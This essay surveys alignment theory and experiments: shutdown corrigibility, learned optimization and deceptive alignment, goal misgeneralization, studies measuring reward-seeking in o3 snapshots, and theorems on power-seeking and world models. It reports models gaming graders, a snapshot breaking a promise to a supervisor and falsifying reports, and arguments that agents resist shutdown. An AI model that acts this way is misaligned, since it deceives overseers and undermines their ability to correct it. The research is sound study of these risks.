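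AI companies now write the requirement into their own rules. Microsoft's draft code of conduct requires its models to accept shutdown. OpenAI's Model Spec makes its models subject to human oversight, and under Anthropic's constitution, Claude models should not undermine people's ability to correct them or shut them down. These documents state the aim in ordinary language and don't require a correction term or neutrality about running time. They closely resemble the 2015 definition, but the companies may not have taken the idea from it, since anyone who sells a powerful machine has reasons to want an off switch. Training models with DReST is still a proposal to companies, and none has said that it uses the method.

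This case supports one of the four claims, incidental usefulness, better than logical induction did. A puzzle from MIRI led a philosopher to a set of theorems, the theorems led to a reward function, and that function measurably changed what language models chose. People who train neural networks did part of this work.

There is also good support for deconfusion, though not for the claim that alignment is hopeless without it. Before 2015, "the machine should let us turn it off" sounded like one requirement. Soares and colleagues separated it into several that can conflict, and ten years later researchers still use their list to find what a proposal leaves out, as the reader who asked about helpers did. With ranked utilities, Nayebi tried to specify one part of an agent's behavior precisely, but his guarantee is too weak over many steps to count as a success.

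The theorems are of little use for predicting what a given network will do unless someone can tell whether it meets their conditions. Thornley's definition of preference helps because researchers can estimate from a model's choices whether it has a preference, without knowing how it works inside. This is far from enough to predict the behavior of every AI system, but it gave experimenters something to measure.

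## Learned optimization: a concept that became experiments

MIRI's work on subsystem alignment, or conflicts between an agent's parts, soon led to a paper that machine learning researchers could read without learning logic. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) examines what happens if gradient descent produces a neural network that is itself searching for something. MIRI supported the research, and Garrabrant was one of the five authors.

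### Two optimizers with two objectives

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap is not an optimizer by this definition, because although it keeps water in the bottle, its designer did the searching. Gradient descent is an optimizer, because it looks for weights that reduce the measured error. Most image classifiers are more like the bottle cap, because gradient descent shaped them to label pictures correctly but they don't search for anything themselves.

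A network could also learn to predict the results of several plans and pick the best, in which case there would be two optimizers. Gradient descent improves the network's score on the training objective, which developers specify. The network, now a learned optimizer, picks its plans by a learned objective. Nobody wrote that objective down, and gradient descent keeps whichever one produced good scores in training.

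Suppose an agent learns to get through mazes in which every door is red. Its training objective gives 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. An objective that gives 1 for reaching anything red would give the same scores in all these mazes. If developers then put the agent in a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, it may go to a blue door, or it may go just as skillfully to a red object.

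Hubinger and colleagues described three ways in which a learned objective can fit the training objective during training but diverge from it later. They illustrated two of these with a cleaning robot.

In proxy alignment, the robot aims at something that usually goes along with a clean floor. It might aim to sweep dusty floors as often as possible, which cleans the room until the robot discovers that it can scatter the dust and sweep again. Or it might aim to collect dust in its vacuum cleaner and start vacuuming up the soil in a potted plant.

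In approximate alignment, the learned objective is an imperfect copy of the training objective. The network has to represent the objective in its weights and may be unable to do so exactly, which can leave small errors that matter only in unusual situations.

In suboptimality alignment, the robot has a bad objective and behaves well only because of a mistake. If it aims to reduce the amount of stuff in existence and wrongly believes that vacuuming destroys dirt, it will clean well until it learns otherwise. Making this robot smarter therefore makes its behavior worse.

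Hubinger and colleagues worried most about a form of proxy alignment they called deceptive alignment. A learned optimizer might understand that training will change it if it scores badly, and score well so that its own objective survives. They thought this would require a network that cares about what happens after its next weight update, knows that training is selecting among possible networks, and expects the threat of modification to end eventually. Such a network would look perfect in training but could behave very differently afterwards.

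### What the distinction made clearer

Alignment researchers had already discussed "optimization daemons", a term that came out of conversations about humans and evolution. Hubinger and colleagues hoped to replace the term, which suggested a creature living inside the machine. In their account, a learned optimizer is the whole network when the algorithm it runs is a search.

They also distinguished outer alignment, which means making the training objective match what the programmers intend, from inner alignment, which means making the learned objective match the training objective. The reward for the agent in the maze was already correct, so changing it would not have helped, and the remedy is to train with doors of several colors. A developer who sees a system misbehave therefore has to find out which mismatch caused it.

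The distinction let people ask when training produces a learned optimizer, what its objective would be, and how anyone could tell. Hubinger and colleagues expected learned optimizers to appear more often on tasks with many varied situations, because one general planner can take up less room in a network than a separate habit for each situation. They said that the conditions were very poorly understood. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) later put the worry in terms closer to ordinary deep learning. They argued that future systems could learn goals that are represented internally, conflict with human interests, and carry over to situations unlike their training.

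### An agent that ran past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) gave the best-known demonstration in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely when they lead to reward, to train an agent to play CoinRun. In this video game, a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and pits to reach a coin. The agent trained on 100,000 computer-generated levels, always with the coin at the far right. When they tested it with the coin in random places, it still jumped over pits and dodged enemies competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

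Langosco and colleagues called this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal. The usual failure in an unfamiliar environment is that the agent plays badly. The researchers also varied the share of training levels that had a randomly placed coin. When as few as 2 percent did, the agent ignored the coin much less often, so the problem was easy to fix once someone knew which two goals training had failed to distinguish.

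In another of their games, the agent earned reward by opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce in training. When Langosco and colleagues made them plentiful, the agent collected keys it had no use for. The researcher Matthew Barnett had proposed this game in a 2019 blog post as a simple way to demonstrate a misaligned learned optimizer, so at least one of the experiments came directly from the theory.

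The experiments did not show that the agents were learned optimizers. An agent with the habit "go right and jump over whatever is in the way" would behave in CoinRun much like one that planned a route to the far wall. Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer by what happens inside the system, so behavior alone can't show whether an agent is one. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) dropped the requirement of internal search in their paper on goal misgeneralization. One of their agents had learned to visit colored spheres in the right order by following a partner who knew it. When they replaced the partner with one that used a wrong order, the agent kept following and losing reward, which it could have done without planning anything.

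### Finding plans inside networks

Researchers had to look inside networks to find out whether they learn to search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network in Leela Chess Zero without the search that programmers wrote for the full program. The network alone picks a move in a single pass. They took puzzles with one best line of play and replaced the network's activity at a single square with its activity from a slightly different position. The damage was unusually large when a piece would move to that square later in the line. They also trained a simple probe, a small model that reads a network's internal activity, and it predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92 percent accuracy.

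Leela's network had learned by imitating the results of that hand-written search, which may have encouraged it to look ahead. Sokoban provides a cleaner case. In this puzzle a player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back, so a careless push can make a level impossible. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that had learned the game from reward alone, with no planning procedure built in. For each square, their probes could predict the direction in which the agent would later push a box from it. When they wrote a different route into the network's activity, the agent tended to follow it. They found that the agent's planning strongly resembled a search that works forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues had reported in 2024 that a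 similar agent sometimes walks in circles before a hard puzzle, which gives the network extra steps of computation before it makes a push.

Planning also seems to emerge in less artificial tasks. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) trained networks to forage for food in a computer-generated landscape. The networks developed memories of food patches and a form of implicit planning, which the researchers could detect only with methods from neuroscience.

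These results answer part of the 2019 question, since gradient descent can produce networks that search without being programmed to. But the plans found in the Sokoban networks aimed at what training had rewarded. The CoinRun agents pursued a wrong goal, with no evidence that they searched. None of these studies found the full case that Hubinger and colleagues described, a network that plainly searches for the wrong thing.

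### Turner's objection, and the argument from counting

Alex Turner's 2022 post *Reward is not the optimization target* challenged the common view that reinforcement learning produces agents that want reward. AIXI maximizes reward by definition, but Turner argued that a trained network generally won't. During training, reward is a number that determines how much an update strengthens the computations behind the agent's recent actions. Suppose a robot gets a reward each time it puts trash away. Training might strengthen a rule such as "if trash is in the center of view, grab it". The rule doesn't mention reward, and a robot that runs on such rules has no particular reason to seize its reward counter if it later learns where it is. Turner compared this to people, who know that certain drugs would strongly stimulate the brain's reward system and mostly avoid them for that reason. One reader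 thought the comparison was weak evidence, because a human brain does much more than search for behavior that earns high reward.

Turner later objected to splitting the problem into outer and inner alignment. He argued that the training objective is a tool for shaping a system, and the system doesn't have to adopt it. A parent can use a sticker chart to teach a child to brush her teeth, and would be dismayed if the child came to care only about stickers. This is a good reason not to treat every difference between the training objective and the system's own objective as a fault. But a developer still has to predict which aims a given reward will produce, and Turner's argument mostly shows that this is hard.

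In 2024, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope criticized a different step, a counting argument that several writers had considered, including Joe Carlsmith in a 2023 report on scheming AI. According to the argument, a network with almost any long-term goal would have a reason to behave well in training, while only a few goals would make it behave well because it wants what its developers want. If training picks more or less at random among networks that score well, it will probably produce a schemer. Belrose and Pope replied that the same reasoning wrongly predicts that trained networks will fail on new data. Suppose a network has learned to read handwritten digits and now sees 100 new images. There are 10^100 ways to label them, nearly all consistent with its training and nearly all badly wrong. Trained networks usually label such images well, so gradient descent evidently doesn't pick at random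 among functions that fit the data.

Hubinger answered that one should count algorithms, giving more weight to simple ones, rather than lists of outputs. That version doesn't predict that networks fail on new digits, but it depends on how simple a scheming network is compared with an honest one, and nobody has a reliable estimate of that. Belrose and Pope's reply therefore removes an easy argument that deceptive alignment is likely, but leaves it possible. They also doubted that networks contain a separate goal, rather than many habits that an observer sums up as a goal. The planning studies do little to settle that doubt, since a network can plan routes through a puzzle without having one goal that governs everything it does.

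### Whom does the model try to please?

By 2026, developers could see language models reasoning openly about how they would be graded. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) summarizes a study by researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests models for deception. In one example, a user asked a model for a random odd number, but a stray block of data suggested that a grader would reward even ones, and the model returned 4.

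Such anecdotes don't measure how strongly a model's behavior depends on what it thinks will earn reward. A model may consider the grader without writing it down, or write it down and act for other reasons. A model that wants to help and one that wants a high score also act alike whenever the grader rewards helping. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues therefore gave models false beliefs and watched how their behavior changed. They accepted Turner's point that a model can earn high reward without any concept of reward, and called a model reward-seeking only to the extent that it represents the grader and acts on beliefs about what the grader rewards.

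The researchers used synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on invented articles, memos and transcripts that all treat some false claim as true. Putting the claim in the model's instructions would have been easier, but the model might have disbelieved it or recognized a test. The documents described only what various parties preferred, never how AI models behaved, so that the model could not simply copy the behavior.

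Their early attempts changed one party's preferences at a time, and this failed. They had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, and when it learned that European law favored a certain coding style, it concluded that the leadership must favor that style too. So they set two parties against each other. One copy of a model learned that the grader likes double quotation marks in code and users like single ones, and another copy learned the reverse. For a feature f, the gap is

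Δ = logit R(grader likes f, users dislike f) − logit R(grader dislikes f, users like f)

where R is how often the model's code shows f, and logit R is ln(R/(1 − R)). The logarithm keeps the measure from flattening out when R is already near 0 or 100 percent. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

They checked the method on three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, each trained to please one of three parties: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it identified the right party every time. On the other three sets of tasks, it was wrong only for the user-pleasing model, which sided slightly with the grader. The original model already leaned toward the grader, and the training to please users had worked least well, so the team attributed the error to this model rather than the measurement.

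They then applied the method to four snapshots from one long reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each snapshot, one for each combination of three styles, six pairs of parties and two directions. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favor over each of users, OpenAI's leadership and European law grew from early to late snapshots. The gaps among those three changed much less, which counts against a general explanation, such as later snapshots paying more attention to everyone's preferences. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

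The most troubling result concerned honesty. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain tool, but can then finish its job only by using it. A late snapshot broke the promise 87 percent of the time after reading documents that said the grader rewards finished tasks and the leadership wants honesty, and 9 percent of the time after reading the reverse. An early snapshot broke it 40 and 24 percent of the time. By the formula above, the gap is about 4.2 for the late snapshot and 0.7 for the early one. A test in which the model was under pressure to falsify regulatory reports showed the same pattern. The late snapshot also broke its promise about 87 percent of the time before it read any of the documents, so it finished the task by default and changed its behavior much only after learning that the grader rewards honesty.

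Models that had learned to cheat for reward also responded more strongly to information about the grader. Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, had trained two such models. On one coding style, the ordinary gpt-oss-120b shifted toward the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, and the cheating version shifted by 86. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model that had learned cheating less thoroughly, the shift rose only from 2 points to 15.

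The o3 evidence comes from a single training run that outsiders can't examine. Models also recalled the planted facts poorly on some tasks, and Højmark and colleagues could not rule out that something in the invented documents favored one party. In December, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reported an attempt to repeat the study on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was one person's course project on a different model, so it doesn't refute the o3 result, but it shows that reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect. Both results are compatible with Turner's argument, which allows that a network could learn to seek reward in some conditions, and they make it more important to know which conditions those are.

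A model that responds to beliefs about the grader is not necessarily seeking reward itself. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* warns that some related motivations are at least as plausible as reward-seeking and carry different risks. Højmark and colleagues' definition deliberately covers both a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake and one that seeks approval to protect another goal, as in deceptive alignment. Their test can detect either kind of model but can't distinguish between them.

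### Predicting which habits spread

In its *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), Apollo Research announced that it would shift its main work from testing models for scheming to a "science of scheming", because tests can't show what the next generation of models will do. In December, Teun van der Weij, Paul Schindler and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood published a formal version of this approach in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). They ask which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait, such as a misaligned habit, more or less common. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures these pressures so that researchers can compare and test explanations they had previously only argued about. The team checked the framework in several training setups and models.

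Work along similar lines makes the idea easier to follow. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, a formula from population genetics. If every trait is copied faithfully, the equation gives

change in a trait's average = Cov(fitness, trait) / average fitness

Suppose a model writes 100 answers, half of them right, and uses numbered steps in 30 of the right answers and 20 of the wrong ones. If training makes each right answer twice as likely as each wrong one, the share of answers with numbered steps rises from 50 percent to (30 × 2 + 20) / (50 × 2 + 50), or about 53 percent, although the reward did not depend on the steps. In a small simulation, traits that went along with good answers spread in this way, traits that went along with bad ones declined, and a trait that never appeared could not change. The agent in CoinRun can be understood similarly, since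 running to the right always went along with reaching the coin.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a related equation at a larger scale. In each training batch, a behavior gains weight in proportion to π × Ā, where π is the share of attempts that show it and Ā is how far those attempts score above average. For example, a behavior in half of all attempts with an advantage of 0.1 gains 0.05 units, while one in 1 percent of attempts with an advantage of 1 gains 0.01. The rarer behavior starts five times more slowly but can catch up as it spreads. Beam's developers compared predictions with results across 318 training runs. Predictions based on both a behavior's frequency before reinforcement learning and how much reward favored it were more accurate than those based on frequency alone.

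Van der Weij and colleagues' framework also predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favors strategies that work in many environments, such as reward-seeking. If a model practices on 10,000 problems of one kind, a trick for that kind can earn reward 10,000 times. If the problems are spread over 1,000 kinds, each trick can earn reward only ten times, but asking "what will the grader reward?" may help on every problem. *Physics of RL*, a blog post about when reward is the optimization target, shows in a toy model that enough variety makes reward-seeking dominate even if it is very rare at first. The boundary where it starts to dominate is roughly a straight line on logarithmic scales, so each tenfold drop in the starting frequency requires multiplying the variety by about the same factor.

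This would be a problem for varied training, the usual remedy for goal misgeneralization. Varied levels taught the CoinRun agent to go to the coin, but varied training might teach a language model to attend to its graders. However, arithmetic, careful reading and a real interest in what the user wants are also useful in many environments, so generality alone doesn't favor reward-seeking over them.

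### Did the experiments need the theory?

Researchers were finding networks that scored well for the wrong reasons before Hubinger and colleagues published "Risks from Learned Optimization". In 2018, a team found that a network for detecting pneumonia had partly learned to recognize which hospital took each X-ray. Developers noticed models reasoning about graders by reading what the models wrote, which doesn't require a theory of agents. The equations for how habits spread come from biology.

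But the experiments on goals probably owe something to the theory. Barnett designed the game with keys and chests to show the problem that Hubinger and colleagues had defined. Højmark and colleagues relied on the older distinction between valuing approval for its own sake and using it as a means, and on Turner's reply to the idea of an agent that wants reward. The claim that the theory is incidentally useful has better support here than in either earlier case, because people who train large models have used these ideas to learn something about their own systems.

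The modest part of the deconfusion claim also has strong support. Separating the training objective from the learned objective changed what people tried to measure, and Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, still argues that a lack of suitable concepts holds alignment science back. But later researchers dropped much of the original definition. Hubinger and colleagues defined an optimizer by its internal search, whereas *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes motivations only as a way to predict what a system does and makes no claim about its internal mechanisms. The useful part was the question of what a system has learned to pursue, which people could ask without settling what an optimizer is. That weakens the stronger part of the claim, that alignment is hopeless until someone resolves such confusions.

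The concept of a learned optimizer doesn't help with precise specification, because it offers no recipe for building an agent. It helps a little with prediction, because the equations forecast how behaviors will spread in networks whose internals nobody understands. But the equations do this by tracking which behaviors earn reward, and they don't need a theory of rational agency, which, according to the prediction claim, alignment depends on.

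## Theorems about any capable agent: seeking power and modelling the world

Studies of learned optimizers can show what a particular network does, but the prediction claim requires results that hold for any capable agent, however it was built. Researchers have proved such theorems about whether agents with different goals tend to seek power, and about whether an agent that can reach many goals must know how its world works.

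### Why most goals favor staying on

In 2008 Steve Omohundro suggested that very different goals would lead AI systems to want some of the same things, such as survival and resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later stated this as the instrumental convergence thesis. Soares and colleagues applied the idea to shutdown, arguing that almost any agent can do better by staying on. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Soares made an early attempt to formalize the thesis, but had to assume that an agent's utility depends on resources.

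*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) dropped that assumption. Its lead author, Alex Turner, later argued that training does not generally produce agents that want reward. The paper modeled the world as a Markov decision process, which has a finite set of states and actions that move an agent between them with fixed probabilities. A reward function gives each state a number. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible, with later rewards counting for less.

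Suppose an agent can accept shutdown, which leaves it in one final state, or stay on and then settle in any of three other final states. It cares about the long run, so only the reward of the final state matters. We don't know its goal, so we draw a reward for each of the four final states independently from the same distribution. Each state is then equally likely to have the highest reward. Shutdown is optimal only if the off state has the highest reward, which happens in one case out of four, and staying on is optimal in the other three. If staying on led to 999 final states, it would be optimal in 999 cases out of 1,000.

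The result depends on the agent's patience. An agent that cares only about the next step compares the reward of the off state with the reward of the state it would occupy while still deciding where to settle. Both rewards come from the same distribution, so staying on is optimal only half the time.

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measure it by how well an optimal agent would do from a given state, averaged over reward functions:

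POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

γ is how much the agent values the next step relative to the present one, and V* is the total reward that an optimal policy collects from state s onward. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for s, because the agent can no longer influence it. The fraction in front turns the total into an average per step. If each state's reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the off state has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. A state that offers a choice of three final states has a power of 3/4, the average of the best of three draws.

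Independent rewards are a crude assumption, since real goals are not random numbers. By 2021 Turner and colleagues had replaced it with an argument from symmetry. If a reward function makes shutdown optimal, say with 10 for the off state and 3, 2 and 1 for the others, then swapping the rewards of the off state and a fixed other state makes staying on optimal. Swapping back restores the original, so different reward functions that favor shutdown always produce different ones that favor staying on. At least as many rearrangements of the rewards therefore favor staying on as favor shutdown. In this example there are 24 ways to arrange the four numbers. The 10 lands on the off state in six of them, and staying on is optimal in the other 18, which is three quarters again.

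Turner and colleagues proved that the argument works in any environment where the futures open after one action include a relabeled copy of the futures open after another, as long as the agent can't reach either set of futures any other way. They also proved a broader result for agents that care only about their average reward over unlimited time. For any given state, most reward functions make it suboptimal for such an agent to end up there permanently. An agent that has been shut down stays in one state forever, so most reward functions favor avoiding shutdown. For example, a Pac-Man player who touches a ghost is stuck at the "game over" screen, while a player who avoids the ghosts can still reach thousands of other lasting situations. Most reward functions therefore favor avoiding the ghosts, although few resemble the game's actual score.

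This is not true by definition, because more power isn't always better for the agent. Turner and colleagues constructed a small environment in which one move leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3. The move toward greater power is optimal for only a third of reward functions, because for the rest it is a detour.

### From optimal agents to trained ones

Turner and colleagues cautioned that they had not proved that superintelligent AI will seek power. In most real tasks, an agent can't observe its whole environment, and learned policies are rarely optimal. Their count also gives every rearrangement of the rewards equal weight, while developers try to choose good ones. They conjectured, but did not prove, that patient agents would gather resources at the expense of others.

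An optimal policy can also use facts that no real agent could discover. There is a policy under which you pick the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say you have the power to win the lottery. Turner and colleagues describe an environment with 10^(10^10) actions, only two of which lead to extra outcomes. Under the theorem, those outcomes count among the agent's options, although an agent that learned by trial and error would almost certainly never find them.

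Turner himself later disputed the result's relevance to AI. In May 2023 he added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, his blog post explaining the theorem, calling the post "beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He objected that the theorem gives reward an unrealistic role. It is about agents that maximize their reward function, but a trained network may end up pursuing something else. So even if most reward functions favor avoiding shutdown, it doesn't follow that most networks trained with them would avoid it.

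By then, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) had extended the result to agents that aren't optimal. An agent's way of making decisions only has to be retargetable, meaning roughly that a change of goal can redirect it toward one outcome as easily as toward another. Suppose an agent thinks of only two of the four final states, picked at random, and takes the better one. Over all rearrangements of the rewards, it is equally likely to take each state, so it also stays on in three quarters of cases. Applying the result to neural networks still requires showing that training can produce goals that favor staying on as easily as goals that favor shutdown. Belrose and Pope objected to a similar step in the counting argument for scheming, since gradient descent evidently doesn't pick at random.

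In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that even the theorem about ideal agents does not support fears of catastrophe. The theorem shows only that agents tend to keep their options open, and an agent might do that to be in the best position to save the whales. Someone who predicts a catastrophe has to show that AI agents would want power badly enough to disempower humanity permanently. For example, money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

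Thorstad also doubts that developers will deploy systems with such extreme goals. He told GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumors to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that models understand such limits, but a model can understand a rule and still break it, as the late o3 snapshot did when it used a tool it had promised not to use.

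Thorstad's most damaging objection concerns how Turner and colleagues count states. He replaces the off state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move among but never leave, where it does only harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has nine states and staying awake still leads to three, the best of the twelve is in Dreamland three times out of four. By the same reasoning as before, most agents would choose to count sheep forever. If they would, developers could remove the danger by offering them Dreamland. If they wouldn't, because any sensible agent would see that the sheep-counting states are much alike, then the number of states is a poor guide to what agents will do.

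One could reply that most goals are about the world outside the machine, which an agent can affect in many ways, but only while it is awake. That is reasonable, but it is an extra assumption, and the theorem was attractive because it seemed to need so few.

### What an agent has to know

Theorists have long suspected that an agent must contain a model of its world to act well in it. In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system", but they proved a much weaker result. Under strong assumptions, a regulator that makes its environment as predictable as possible always responds to a given state in the same way. But it might respond to every state in the same way, which hardly counts as a model. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks took the opposite position, arguing that intelligent behavior can come from reacting directly to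 the world, because the world is its own best model.

The recent theorems come from Google DeepMind, not from MIRI. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that any agent that makes good decisions across a large enough range of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. For example, a robot that takes an umbrella whenever the barometer is low will do well until someone tampers with the barometer. To do well after that change and many others, it has to know that low air pressure causes both the low reading and the rain, and that the barometer does not cause the rain.

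In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel, Everitt and a colleague then considered an agent whose world stays the same but which has to reach many different goals. They pointed out that it needs to know less than an agent whose world changes. If two things always change at the same moment, the agent can plan for any goal without knowing which of them causes the other. But it does need to know how likely each action is to lead to each result.

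To state this precisely, Richens and colleagues needed to measure how good an agent is and how hard its goals are. They measure the agent by its regret, which is how far it falls short of the best possible agent, and express regret as a failure rate δ. The agent's chance of reaching a goal must be at least 1 − δ times the best chance any policy could have. If the best possible chance is 80 percent and δ is 0.25, the agent must succeed at least 60 percent of the time. They measure a goal's difficulty by its depth, n, which is the number of subgoals the agent has to reach in order. "Clean the kitchen, then clean the living room, then return to the charger" has a depth of three. A goal can also offer alternatives, such as cleaning the rooms in the other order. Richens and colleagues write goals in temporal logic, which a reader had recommended to Dewey.

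The theorem assumes a world with finitely many states, all of which the agent can observe. The probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. Let P be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. If the agent's failure rate is at most δ on every goal up to depth n, an observer can calculate an estimate P̂ from its choices alone, and the error is limited:

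|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 at depth 101 and 0.02 at depth 1,001. Even if the agent does only a tenth as well as the best possible one (δ = 0.9), the error at depth 1,001 is at most about 0.065. So an agent that can pursue very long goals must have an accurate model, even if it often fails.

Richens and colleagues also proved, however, that the choices of an agent that looks only one step ahead need not reveal anything about the probabilities, even if the agent is optimal. Such an agent only has to pick the best action, and if all actions have the same effects, any choice is optimal.

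### Reading a probability from an agent's choices

The proof describes a procedure that extracts the probabilities. Suppose that a robot can push a door that opens 30 percent of the time, and an observer who doesn't know this number wants to find it. The observer has the robot step either left or right and then push the door ten times. If it steps left, it succeeds if the door opens at most k times. If it steps right, it succeeds if the door opens more than k times. The robot can't change the door's odds, so it should pick whichever result is more likely, and its first step reveals its choice.

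The observer repeats the question with increasing values of k. The door has a 38 percent chance of opening at most twice in ten pushes and a 65 percent chance of opening at most three times, so an optimal robot steps right when k is 2 and left when k is 3. The observer subtracts a half from the value at which the robot switches and divides by the number of pushes, which gives (3 − 0.5)/10 = 0.25. With 100 pushes, the robot switches at 30 and the estimate is 0.295. Ten pushes make a goal of depth 21, one for the first step and two for each push, since the robot has to reach the door and push it, then get the right result.

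A robot that makes mistakes may switch too early or too late. If δ is 0.5, it may pick the less likely alternative as long as it is at least half as likely as the other. With ten pushes it could switch at 2, 3 or 4, so the estimate could be 0.15, 0.25 or 0.35. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and result recovers the complete model.

This procedure resembles that of Ramsey and de Finetti, who inferred a person's probabilities from the bets the person would accept. A person's bets may reflect false beliefs, but Richens and colleagues assume that the agent succeeds in the real world, so the probabilities they recover must be close to the true ones. They also need only the agent's choices, whereas Bush and colleagues had to read a network's internal activity to find its plans in Sokoban. The procedure would therefore work even on a system whose developer keeps its weights private.

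They tested a simplified version of the procedure on a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on different numbers of random steps in this world, with ten agents for each number. The table gives the average error in the recovered probabilities.

| Training steps | Goal depth 10 | Goal depth 50 | Goal depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
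| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Deeper goals reduced the error, but only up to a point, and most of the remaining error probably came from the agents themselves. In 10,000 steps, an agent tries each of the 100 state-action pairs about 100 times, and an estimate of a 0.2 probability from 100 tries is typically off by about 0.03.

The agents also violated the theorem's main assumption. Each failed completely on some goals, so its worst-case failure rate was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing. The procedure still recovered good estimates when the agents did well on average, which is encouraging for its use on real systems.

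However, all of the test agents learned an explicit model and planned with it. The experiment showed that the procedure can recover a model already known to exist from the agent's choices alone. It did not test the theorem's more surprising implication, that a capable network with no built-in model must have learned one anyway.

### Do language model agents meet the assumptions?

Language model agents break most of the theorem's assumptions. A coding agent sees the files it opens and the output of its commands, but not the state of every server it contacts or what its user is thinking. Its world is not finite in any useful sense, and it changes as other people edit the same files. The agent can't always return to an earlier state, for example after sending an email. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, whereas the theorem assumes that the agent always does the same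 thing in the same situation. No one has shown that these agents are reliably competent on goals with hundreds of subgoals.

The last assumption is weaker than it looks, because Richens and colleagues' proof requires competence only on the goals that the observer asks about. But those goals are unusual. Almost nobody wants a door to open at most 30 times out of 100, for example, so an agent could be excellent at ordinary work and still answer such questions badly.

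*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) relaxes three of the conditions. Cifuentes works at Dovetail Research, a group that studies agent foundations, so this is a case of the older field building on a theorem from an AI company. He first allows agents that choose at random. The failure rate must then be below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin between the observer's two alternatives always has at least half of the best possible chance of success, and its choices reveal nothing. The limit on the error is also looser, at about 0.11 instead of 0.07 for P = 0.3 and δ = 0.1 at depth 101.

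Cifuentes also simplifies the goals. "At most three openings in ten pushes" covers 176 different sequences of results, and an agent would have to handle all of them as one goal. He compares just two sequences, such as one opening against several failures in a row. If the door opens 30 percent of the time, the probability of three failures in a row is 34 percent and that of four is 24 percent. An optimal robot therefore prefers three failures to one opening, and one opening to four failures. From these two choices, an observer can work out that the probability of the door opening is between 0.276 and 0.318. Richens and colleagues had used goals like these in their experiment, and Cifuentes proved that with them the error shrinks faster as goals get deeper than under the original theorem.

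His result for agents that can't see everything is harder to interpret, because the theorem still holds in a world where every state looks the same to the agent. If the robot with the door is blindfolded but has unlimited time, it will eventually push the door ten times by wandering and acting at random, and no other strategy does better. It only needs to know whether to step left or right at the start. That depends on the door's true odds, which a blindfolded robot has no obvious way to learn. The theorem assumes that the robot is competent at goals about a door it can't see, but only a robot that already knew the odds could be competent at them.

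Cifuentes recognizes the oddity. He notes that if the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an optimal agent would not need to know the hidden world, and that a cost for taking too long might make the theorem false. What a capable agent must learn about the parts of the world it can't see is therefore still an open question, and the one that matters most for language models. His version also still assumes a finite, unchanging world.

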